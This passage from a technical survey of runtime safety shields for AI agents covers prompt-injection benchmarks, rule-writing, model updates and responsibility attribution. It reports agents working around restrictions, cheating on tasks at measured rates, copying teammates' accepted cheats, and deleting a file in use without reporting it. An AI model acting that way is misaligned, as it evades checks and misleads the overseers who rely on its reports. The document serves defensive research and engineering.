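| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, model as judge | Under attack, VeriGuard |
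|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. These results therefore do not show that the proof stopped any attacks, though it may still prevent errors that the benchmark does not contain.

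### Predicting a violation

Some harm develops over several steps, each of which is harmless on its own. A household robot may turn on the stove, leave to collect a parcel, and stay away too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), apparently the new name of Pro2Guard, is designed to stop such sequences early. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs, and uses these frequencies to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the task or adds a warning to the model's instructions.

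They tested both responses on a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o mini:

| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevented most of the harm but also most of the work. The warning allowed more of the work, but the model could ignore it. With the probabilities computed in advance, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

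ProbGuard's formal guarantee covers the accuracy of the estimate and requires enough recorded runs. According to the ProbGuard paper, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. The experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee did not apply to the results in the table. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next. Because the frequencies describe one agent, a new model may require new recordings.

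Choosing the threshold is difficult too. In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms on a set of safe runs. But in three of the seven scenarios that led to a violation, the warning came less than a second beforehand. A threshold of 0.5 gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but flagged 75 per cent of safe runs.

### Rules written by models

Writing rules by hand takes time, so many of these systems have a model write them. In the AgentSpec study, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model three sample rules. For two of the three kinds of agent, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the remaining risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, but they also give 95.56 per cent as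 the share of risky cases the rules stopped. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so it is unclear how many the rules missed.

The faulty rules were either too narrow or too broad. Some protected only the files named in the examples and left similar files exposed. Another did not cover the hazard of heating a kettle filled with wine. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In the driving test, a speed limit for fog and rain covered only the fast lane, and a rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly for anything within five metres.

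Progent's results suggest that models can write useful policies when the task is clear. The first policy, which the model wrote from the user's request alone, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, the remaining successful attacks mostly involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules specifying which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero. Without that information, even a more capable model could not have reliably told the tools apart.

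Later models are much stronger than o1 and GPT-4o, so they probably make fewer mistakes in writing rules. But some of the errors came from vague requests. For example, "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" does not specify which results count as unsafe, so someone who knows the rule's purpose has to decide. Reviewers can look for such gaps by testing each rule on cases it should allow as well as cases it should block.

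### After a blocked call

A blocked agent usually keeps working, so the response affects both safety and the number of tasks completed. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses on Agent Security Bench, using VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
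| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

Ending the task resulted in zero completions because these runs all contained an attack. Asking for a new plan without blocking anything left the final decision to the agent, and some attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending call and asking for a new plan worked best. The choice of response may explain much of VeriGuard's advantage over a model used as a judge. When VeriGuard only blocked the call, it completed 44.6 per cent of tasks, close to the judge's 40.2 per cent.

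An explanation helps an honest agent find a permitted route, but it can also encourage an agent to look for another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent. Progent's default message to the agent includes the phrase "try other tools or arguments". Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its agents had often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Such attempts fail if the rules cover every route to the harm, but if there are gaps, each new attempt is another chance to find one.

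Designers can match the response to the seriousness of the rule. An agent that asks for a second $150 refund can receive an explanation and continue, because the running total limits the loss. An attempt to leave a testing environment calls for ending the task and alerting a person, the response Anthropic chose for its classifier.

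## Keeping the guarantee through model updates and distribution shift

Designers choose a shield's rules and responses for a specific agent and environment, but the agent and environment change after approval. For example, a company replaces the agent's model with a newer version, a plant installs a stronger pump, or an office adds a tool. The shield keeps approving and blocking actions as before, so its behaviour may not show that its guarantee no longer holds.

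### Five kinds of change

The effect on the guarantee depends on which part of the system has changed. Engineers may change the policy by retraining the agent or switching to another model. The environment may change so that the same action has different results. A new camera or classifier may produce different readings or labels for the same scene. Someone may update neighbouring agents or their shields, and the agent itself may gain new tools or actions.

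In the table, "yes" means the guarantee carries over without further work. A calibrated monitor has an error rate that its designers measured on recorded runs. A model-judged guard is a classifier or language model that decides whether an action breaks a rule. These two have only a measured or estimated error rate, so for them "no" means the old rate may not apply.

| Change | Worst-case shield | Shield with a limit on total risk | Rules in ordinary code | Calibrated monitor | Model-judged guard |
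|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Changed environment | if the model still includes every response that occurs | if the model's probabilities are still right | if the rules concern only the agent's own calls | no | no |
| Changed sensors or labels | if the labels are still correct | if the labels are still correct | if the labels are still correct | no | no |
| Updated neighbours | if they stay within the actions the model allows them | if they still act with the modelled probabilities | if no rule depends on what they do | no | no |
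| New tools or actions | if the shield blocks them until designers model them | if the shield blocks them until designers model them | if the layer blocks calls that no rule allows | no | no |

One update can combine several changes. A new language model may come with a built-in tool that runs code, so a company that means to replace only the policy also gives the agent new actions.

### Why a worst-case shield survives a new policy

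The safety game does not include a policy. A policy only chooses among the actions that the shield allows, so new weights cannot take the system out of the winning region. This holds even for a policy trained to make the tank overflow.

The guarantee depends on how the policy connects to the shield. Suppose a new network for the water tank takes 1.5 seconds to choose an action instead of one. The original shield lets the valve stay open at 98 litres because at most 2 litres can arrive before the next decision. In 1.5 seconds, 3 litres can arrive, which would overflow the tank. To prevent this, the shield must supply a safe action whenever the agent is late.

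Methods that learn from an agent's behaviour depend on the policy more directly. ProbGuard's estimates come from recordings of one agent. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield simulates the agent's current policy, so it takes new weights into account, but the new policy may visit states where the learned environment model is inaccurate. A classifier's miss rate depends on the actions it judges, and a new agent may break a rule in ways the designers never tested.

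An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An unchanged version number is therefore weak evidence that a guard's measured error rate still applies, and an update to one agent can change what its neighbours do.

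### How much models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives an idea of how much a change of model can matter. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results and describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

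| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly eight among Google's models alone. Suppose a guard misses one cheat in 100 and the agent carries out 10,000 such tasks. The guard would miss about 8 cheats at Gemini 4 Neon's rate and about 63 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. This assumes the guard detects both models' cheats equally well, which can't be known without testing it on each. A rule in ordinary code that forbids deleting a file in use would block the deletion whichever model attempted it, provided the label "in use" is correct.

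Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and cheating rates in test scenarios do not predict rates in a company's own work. The ranking also depends on the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection. Changing models can therefore reduce one risk and increase another, so a single score is a poor basis for approving the change.

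### A stronger pump for the water tank

The worst-case shield has its own weakness, which is a change in the environment. Suppose a new pump raises the tank's greatest net inflow from 2 to 3 litres a second. An opened valve must still stay open for three seconds, so a tank at the old opening limit of 94 litres can now reach 103. Repeating the calculation with the new flow rate gives lower limits:

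| Decision | Limit with old pump | Limit with new pump |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 94 litres or below | 91 litres or below |
| Keep the valve open, once free to close it | 98 litres or below | 97 litres or below |

The limits for closing the valve stay the same because the outflow has not changed. Of the 606 states, 594 are now safe, compared with 597 before. The small program that checks a winning region would immediately reject the old region. For example, the old region includes a tank at 96 litres whose valve must stay open for two more seconds. One second later, the level can be 99 litres with the valve still required to stay open for another second, and that state is outside the old region.

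Engineers also have to choose when to switch. If they start the new pump and the new shield while the tank is in that state at 96 litres, the level can reach 102 litres and no permitted action will stop it. They should wait until the valve is free to change its setting, because every level from 0 to 100 litres is then in the new winning region.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

If nobody tells the shield's designers about the pump, the shield has to detect the change from measurements. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether each change from one measurement to the next is consistent with the environment model. Checking only whether the level is still below 100 litres would detect the problem too late, because that check fails only once the tank has overflowed.

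In their own water-tank example, the controller chooses the net flow f directly, and the level x must stay between 0 and m. The controller must choose again within ε seconds. If t is the time since the last choice and x⁺ is the new level, the check is:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f·t ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The first part keeps the chosen flow low enough that the tank cannot overflow before the next choice. The equation compares the new level with the predicted one, and the last part detects a late decision. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 94 and the controller has to choose every 2 seconds. The limit is then 3 litres a second, so a flow of 2 is allowed. After 2 seconds the level should be 98, so a reading of 99 fails the check even though the tank has not overflowed.

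The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives this formula from the model. It starts from the claim that some run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one, then solves the equations of motion and simplifies. Whatever it cannot prove in advance becomes arithmetic for the monitor to evaluate on the measured values. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, every measured state is safe.

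ModelPlex generates three kinds of check:

- A model monitor tests whether the latest change fits the model.
- A controller monitor tests whether the controller's choice is one that the proof allows, and a safe default replaces the choice if it is not.
- A prediction monitor tests whether the choice would still be safe if the world deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

An exact equation would fail constantly because no sensor is perfect. Designers therefore add allowances for measurement error, clock drift and disturbances, so that only larger deviations trigger the fallback controller. These allowances let some faults go unnoticed. The model of the tank with the on-off valve allows any net inflow from 0 to 2 litres a second, so a sensor reading stuck at 94 litres is consistent with the model even while the tank fills. The equation in Mitsch and Platzer's tank would reveal the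 same fault at once, unless the chosen flow was zero.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state is only partly observable. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carry the proof through to the executable program and test the result on ordinary robot hardware. The only remaining assumption about the physical world is that the environment matches the model, which verified monitors check while the robot runs.

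### What remains once the check fails

Sometimes a check fails too late to help. Suppose the valve opens at 94 litres and the new pump runs at full rate. After one second the level is 97, a rise of 3 litres where the model allows 2, so the model monitor reports a violation. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the level reaches 103. If the three-second rule only protects the valve from wear, the fallback controller can break the rule and close the valve at 97. If the valve physically cannot close sooner, the warning does not help. If the pump had first run at full rate with the tank at 50 litres, the same check would have failed at 53, leaving plenty of time to react.

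To guarantee safety after a deviation, designers have to bound the deviation beforehand. In the tank, allowing for 1 extra litre a second over all three seconds lowers the opening limit to 91, the same limit they would have set had they known about the new pump. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit. In that case, the most the fallback controller can do is reduce the danger as early as the measurements permit.

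A learning agent has another option. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), restrict the agent to verified actions while the model monitor passes, and allow it any action once the monitor fails. Their reasoning is that a proof about a false model gives no reason to prefer the actions it approved. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another, and counted the starting states from which the learned policy crashed, fell too far behind or kept a steady distance. In half the tests, a disturbance sometimes moved the cars closer together, with a probability of 5 per cent. After 100,000 training steps the results were:

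| Environment | Learning method | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| As modelled | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| With disturbance | ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| With disturbance | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, but mostly by making the car too cautious, since it kept a steady distance when started from under 4 per cent of the starting states. The disturbance was also small and infrequent, so the car usually returned to a modelled situation soon afterwards. When Fulton and Platzer rewarded the agent for returning to modelled situations, the number of crashing states at the highest level of disturbance fell from 41 to 34. After a permanent change such as a new pump, there may be no modelled situation to return to, and letting the agent open the valve at will would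 be reckless. A fallback controller that closes the inflow is better wherever one exists.

### Keeping several models in play

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for an environment that deviates from its model by starting with several candidate models. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, the algorithm discards every model that does not fit what happened, which usually gives the agent more actions to choose from.

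Suppose engineers know that the tank's pump delivers a constant net inflow of 2, 3 or 4 litres a second, but not which. The corresponding opening limits are 94, 91 and 88 litres, so the shield starts with the lowest, 88. The valve opens at 50 litres, and one second later the level is 53. Only the 3-litre model fits this reading, so the limit rises to 91. The algorithm can also favour safe actions that help distinguish the models, such as opening the valve early, while the level is low.

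This works because the models make different predictions. If they set only upper bounds, such as "at most 3" and "at most 4", no measurement of 3 or less can rule out the looser bound. The shield then has to stay at 88 litres unless someone decides that the higher rate will never occur.

The proof assumes that one of the original models is accurate. That model never fails a check, so the algorithm never discards it and permits only actions that are safe under it. The proof also assumes that some action is always safe under all the remaining models. This assumption fails if, for example, one model requires a car to brake and another requires it to accelerate.

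If the pump is erratic, the algorithm may discard all three models. As written, it then permits every action, because every action is trivially safe under an empty list of models. The shield therefore needs an added rule that triggers the fallback controller when the list is empty.

Fulton and Platzer also describe ways to generate candidate models together with their proofs. Software can replace an unknown quantity with a measured value, add a disturbance to the equations, or make a stationary obstacle move, and then revise the proof to match. They tested the method on cruise control in which an unknown factor, constant within each episode, scaled the car's relative acceleration. The new method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method.

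A discarded model can become accurate later, for instance when someone refits the old pump. In another experiment, a car had to cross a junction and then avoid a pedestrian, and the algorithm restored the full list of models between the two tasks. Operators of the tank could do the same after any maintenance, as long as the tank is in a state that is safe under all the restored models when they do it.

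### Monitors calibrated on past runs

Some systems are too complicated to model, but engineers can record how they behave. Conformal prediction uses such records to bound a forecast's error. Suppose software forecasts the tank's highest level over the next ten seconds. Engineers record 99 runs, note how far the true peak exceeded the forecast in each, and take the 95th smallest error, say 1.8 litres. The monitor adds this to every new forecast. A forecast of 97 litres becomes 98.8, which is safe, but a forecast of 98.5 becomes 100.3, so the monitor raises an alarm.

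If a new run comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95 per cent. In general, for K recorded runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the engineers use the error in position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The forecast may come from any method, including a neural network. A poor forecaster only makes the margin larger.

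The 95 per cent guarantee is an average over all runs. If only 4 runs in 100 end in an overflow, the monitor could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to one forecast at a time, so the chance of an error grows over a long run.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier monitors of this kind by Lindemann and others to changed conditions. This requires a measure of how much conditions have changed, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. Coverage is the probability of an event, so if the distance is at most 0.03, a monitor with at least 95 per cent coverage under the old conditions has at least 92 per cent under the new ones.

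Engineers who want to keep 95 per cent can choose a larger recorded error. Their formula then gives the following requirements:

| Largest total variation distance | Coverage needed under old conditions | Fewest recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 24 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | not achievable | none is enough |

With 99 runs and a distance of 0.03, the monitor would set its margin using the 98th smallest error, which is the second largest. At a distance of 0.05, no finite margin gives the guarantee, however many runs the engineers record under the old conditions.

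The arithmetic is sound, but it requires an upper bound on the distance, which Zhao and colleagues assume they know and engineers rarely do. In their simulated F-16 flights, the random noise in the altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet at design time and 3.5 feet in use. Over the 106 time steps that the specification covers, the total variation distance between the two sets of flights is at least 0.46, because small differences at each step accumulate. A bound that large would rule out a guarantee of even 80 per cent coverage.

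Only the shift in the forecast errors matters. Zhao and colleagues point out that this shift can never exceed the shift in the full trajectories and may be much smaller. But engineers can't measure it without runs from the new conditions. Estimating a failure rate near 5 per cent to within 3 percentage points takes about 200 runs, which is also enough to recalibrate the monitor from scratch. The robust version is therefore most useful before such data exist, for example when engineers move a robot from a simulator to a laboratory. The distance is then a judgement that someone should justify in writing. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same technique to a wider class of specifications and also adjusts for the shift.

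A new policy causes a distribution shift for a monitor based on recorded runs, because it changes the runs. Connecting the monitor's alarm to a fallback controller also causes a shift, because the recorded runs did not include the controller's interventions.

### Shields that revise their model

An adaptive shield updates itself instead of relying on engineers to recalibrate or recompute. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) describe a shield that builds a simplified probabilistic model of its environment while it runs and keeps revising both the model and itself from observations. They demonstrate it on city traffic, where flows change in ways nobody can fully specify beforehand.

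Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start without any model in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their shield learns an automaton from observed runs and blocks actions that the automaton links to a violation. In their experiments, this prevented undesired exploration during training, often improved the final controller and did not add prohibitive delay. The method assumes that the same actions by the agent and the environment always have the same result. Like any method that starts without a model, it cannot rule out a danger unlike anything in the runs it has observed.

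Loosening a shield needs much better evidence than tightening it, which is usually harmless as long as the stricter rules leave a safe action in the system's current state. If a surge in the water supply occurs on one day in 1,000, a 100-day record has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no surge. A shield that lowered its estimate of the greatest inflow after 100 quiet days would raise its opening limit, leaving it too high for the next surge. An agent that influences the shield's data can cause the same error, even unintentionally, if its policy never visits the states where the danger would appear.

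*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) loosens the shield more carefully. Experts prove safety for a model with unknown quantities, and the shield permits more actions as run-time data narrow the bounds on those quantities. The method requires these inferences to be statistically sound, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

### Shields that revise their specification

Designers may also need to change the rule itself, for example when a robot discovers an obstacle and has a new area to avoid. If they can foresee the possible changes, they can prepare for them. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) builds shields for a family of specifications, so that the shield can adapt when the applicable one becomes known.

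Unforeseen changes are harder. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has software rewrite the specification when the environment breaks an assumption. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification has two parts:

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system

If an assumption is false, the whole formula is true whatever the system does, so a shield could let the tank overflow and still satisfy it. The repair restores a specification that can be enforced and achieved, and weakens the goals only when necessary. A logical repair can still be a bad decision. For the new pump, at least three repairs make the formula consistent with the measurements:

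| Repair | New opening limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an inflow of up to 3 litres a second | 91 litres | the valve cannot open at 92 to 94 litres |
| Also shorten each valve setting from three seconds to two | 94 litres | more wear on the valve |
| Allow a level of up to 103 litres | 94 litres | water on the floor |

The last repair gives the agent as much freedom as before, so software that measured only permissiveness might choose it. The formula doesn't include the tank's 100-litre capacity or the fact that a worn valve is cheaper than a flooded room, so designers have to mark which clauses software may change.

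A shield can reasonably tighten its rules automatically but require a person's approval to loosen them, as Progent does for tool permissions. However, a stricter rule is not safer if it leaves a moving car with no permitted action.

### Re-approval after a change

The following procedure applies to all five kinds of change. The order of the steps matters because a later test is worth little if it depends on an assumption that nobody has rechecked.

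1. **List everything that changed.** Compare the versions of the policy, environment model, sensors, labelling function, neighbouring agents and their shields, and tools. Include repairs, suppliers' updates and changes in stored memory, and find out whether the update triggers any legal duty. Until approval, run the old version or the fallback controller, provided that the change has not made these unsafe too.
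2. **Recheck each assumption by measurement.** For the tank, measure the greatest inflow and outflow at full power, the valve's closing time and the agent's slowest decision. Compare sensor readings with an independent gauge. For a software agent, try to reach each forbidden result through every new tool.
3. **Test the old winning region against the revised model.** If any permitted action can now lead outside it, compute a new region. If the new region excludes every state in which the system has to work, return to the specification or the equipment.
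4. **Have a person approve every looser rule.** That person should know what the rule protects and should see which newly permitted actions it would allow. An engineer who approves a level of 103 litres should first have to confirm that the tank can hold it.
5. **Recalibrate whatever rests on data.** Record new runs with the new policy and its neighbours in place. Measure each guard's misses and false alarms on the new agent's own actions, including its attempts to get round a refusal. State the confidence interval, and do not carry over an error rate from another model.
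6. **Test the whole system with the shield on.** Count interventions and unfinished tasks, and look for deadlock between agents. Then introduce faults on purpose, such as a stuck sensor, a late decision or an inflow above the modelled limit, and confirm that the fallback controller takes over in time.
7. **Switch over in a safe state.** The system must be in the new shield's winning region at that moment. For the tank, wait until the valve is free to change its setting.
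8. **Limit the first period of use.** Begin with one machine or with small permissions, keep the model monitor on, and decide in advance which readings will end the trial. A return to the old version needs the same check of states, because the old shield may be unsafe with the new pump.
9. **Record the approval and what would end it.** Name the approver, the versions tested, the assumptions and the evidence for each. For the tank, the record should say that approval lapses if anyone changes the pump or the valve, or if the net inflow ever exceeds 3 litres a second.

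## Deciding who is responsible when a shielded agent does harm

A record of this kind names the people behind each assumption. If a shielded agent still does harm, someone has to work out which of them, if any, is responsible. Logicians have exact definitions of responsibility for multi-agent systems, and under these definitions the shield is often the responsible party.

### When the shield is the responsible party

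*Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (Bulling and Dastani, 2013) defines a group of agents as responsible for an outcome if the group can prevent it whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group within it can. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to harm that has already happened. The test is whether the group had a strategy for preventing the harm at some earlier point in the run, and whether its members knew enough to follow it. Bob did not know enough when he picked a straw.

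A correctness proof for a shield establishes this ability to prevent harm. In the notation used earlier, it shows that ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩G¬harm is true in every state of the winning region. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) proves that, if the parties remember everything they have observed, a group that is able from the start to prevent an event contains a responsible group in every run where the event still happens.

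In the earlier example, two robot arms carrying a pane of glass leave a responsibility void if the pane falls. If the designers add a shield that can lock both grippers, the shield can save the pane whatever the arms do. The design then passes the check because the shield counts as a responsible party for every fall. But the owner of the pane is no better off, because nobody can question the shield, punish it or ask it to pay for the glass.

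Bulling and Dastani describe their notion of responsibility as "free of any moral connotation", since they define it by who could have prevented an outcome, regardless of whether they should have. In their example, two drivers will crash if both set off, unless a relative of one driver poisons that driver first. Each of the three could have prevented the crash, so under this definition the relative who poisoned nobody is as responsible as the drivers.

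The proof also establishes this power only within the model. If the model was inaccurate, investigators have to correct it and redo the calculation. With the stronger pump, the tank's shield could still have prevented an overflow by keeping the valve closed above 91 litres. If a burst pipe had poured water straight into the tank and caused an overflow, the shield could not have prevented it and would not be responsible even under this definition.

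A shield that can only block actions creates a new responsibility void, like the one between the clemency board and the governor. Suppose a gas valve needs to be closed but stays open. The agent could not have guaranteed that it would close, because the shield might have blocked the command, and the shield could not issue the command itself. Designers can remove this void by letting the shield close the valve.

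Adding a shield can also leave too many parties responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, and warn of a "circle of blame" between the developers and owners of two cars that collide. They prove that when two agents act in turn and observe each other's moves, the only way to rule out this shared responsibility is to give one agent complete control over the outcome. A shield therefore adds a second responsible party if the learned agent had a safe option of its own.

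### Degrees of responsibility at a junction

These definitions only sort parties into responsible and not responsible. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

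Suppose three automated vehicles reach a junction that has room for one. Harm occurs if at least two enter, and all three do. Keeping one vehicle out would not have helped, because the other two would still have collided. That vehicle's entry would have been decisive only if one of the other two had stayed out. This is one additional change, so k is 1 and each vehicle's entry has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If each vehicle has a local shield that failed to stop it, each shield's failure also has degree 1/2. A central shield that could have stopped all three would have prevented the collision by itself, so for its failure k is 0 and the degree is 1.

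With ten vehicles, eight others would have to stay out before one vehicle's entry became decisive, so the degree of responsibility for each vehicle, and for each local shield, falls to 1/9. The central shield's degree stays at 1.

Degrees of responsibility are not shares of a fixed total. For three vehicles with both local shields and a central one, they add up to 4. The central shield leaves each vehicle's degree at 1/2, so this measure does not support the idea that a shield relieves the agents' developers of responsibility.

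The degree of responsibility depends on how the investigator describes the events. The central shield's failure to stop ten vehicles has degree 1 if it is treated as one event, but if the investigator lists ten separate failures, each has degree 1/9. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits first. Her throw has degree 1/2 in a model that includes only who threw, but can have degree 1 in a model that also includes whose rock hit the bottle. For a central shield, one event is the better description if a single fault caused all the failures.

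Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to find weak points. If a component has degree 1 for a system's correct behaviour, the system fails without it. Suppose the junction has two central shields, either of which can prevent a collision. When both work, each has degree 1/2 for the safe outcome, because the junction stays safe if only one fails. Each has degree 1 for a collision that happens when both fail, because either could have prevented it. A company can therefore make the junction safer by adding a backup shield, without lowering anyone's degree of responsibility for a collision.

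Logicians disagree about whether failing to block an action counts as causing harm. Chockler and Halpern's measure treats such a failure like any other event. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. For them, a doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death can be strategically but not causally responsible. A shield that fails to interrupt a moving robot resembles the absent doctor. An enforcement layer that forwards a harmful tool call is arguably different, because the call takes effect only if the layer forwards it.

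### Dividing responsibility for a risk

Both measures so far assume that the result of each act is certain. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two vehicles approaching an icy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. If they brake, the first vehicle fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the chance of a crash when both brake is 0.12. When neither brakes, the avoidable part of the risk is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and this is the amount of responsibility to divide between them.

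Mu and Najib divide responsibility for the crash using the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory. In the calculation, the vehicles commit to their actual behaviour one at a time, while any vehicle that has not yet committed does its best to prevent a crash. A vehicle's share is the amount by which its commitment raises the risk, averaged over every possible order. If the first vehicle commits to not braking before the second vehicle has committed, the risk rises from 0.12 to 0.6. If it commits after the second, the risk rises from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of these increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The first vehicle has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

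Suppose the junction also has a central shield that can apply both vehicles' brakes but fails to do so. Repeating the calculation with three parties gives shares of about 0.35 for the first vehicle, 0.15 for the second and 0.39 for the shield. Here the shield does reduce the vehicles' shares, because the total stays at 0.88.

The two methods can be compared at the junction without ice, where every vehicle enters:

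| Party | Degree, three vehicles | Degree, ten vehicles | Share, three vehicles | Share, ten vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle, no central shield | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Each vehicle, with central shield | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/55 |
| Central shield | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/11 |

Dividing responsibility into shares of a fixed total suits compensation, since a victim should be paid for the damage only once. It suits blame less well, because if two people could each have prevented a death, the presence of the second does not halve the blame of the first. With a fixed total, a large share for the shield always leaves a small one for the agent, so a developer who points to the shield's share has no independent evidence that the agent's part was small.

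Mu and Najib's method assigns no one responsibility for risk that the parties could not avoid. If both vehicles brake on the ice and still crash, each has a share of zero. The robot crossing three ledges faced a 10 per cent risk on its safest route, and its shield allowed 19 per cent, so the method divides only the extra 9 percentage points. Someone also decided to send the robot across the ledges, but the model does not include that decision. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalise moral responsibility.

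### Blame and what the designer knew

A degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by their probabilities:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

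In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fires it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

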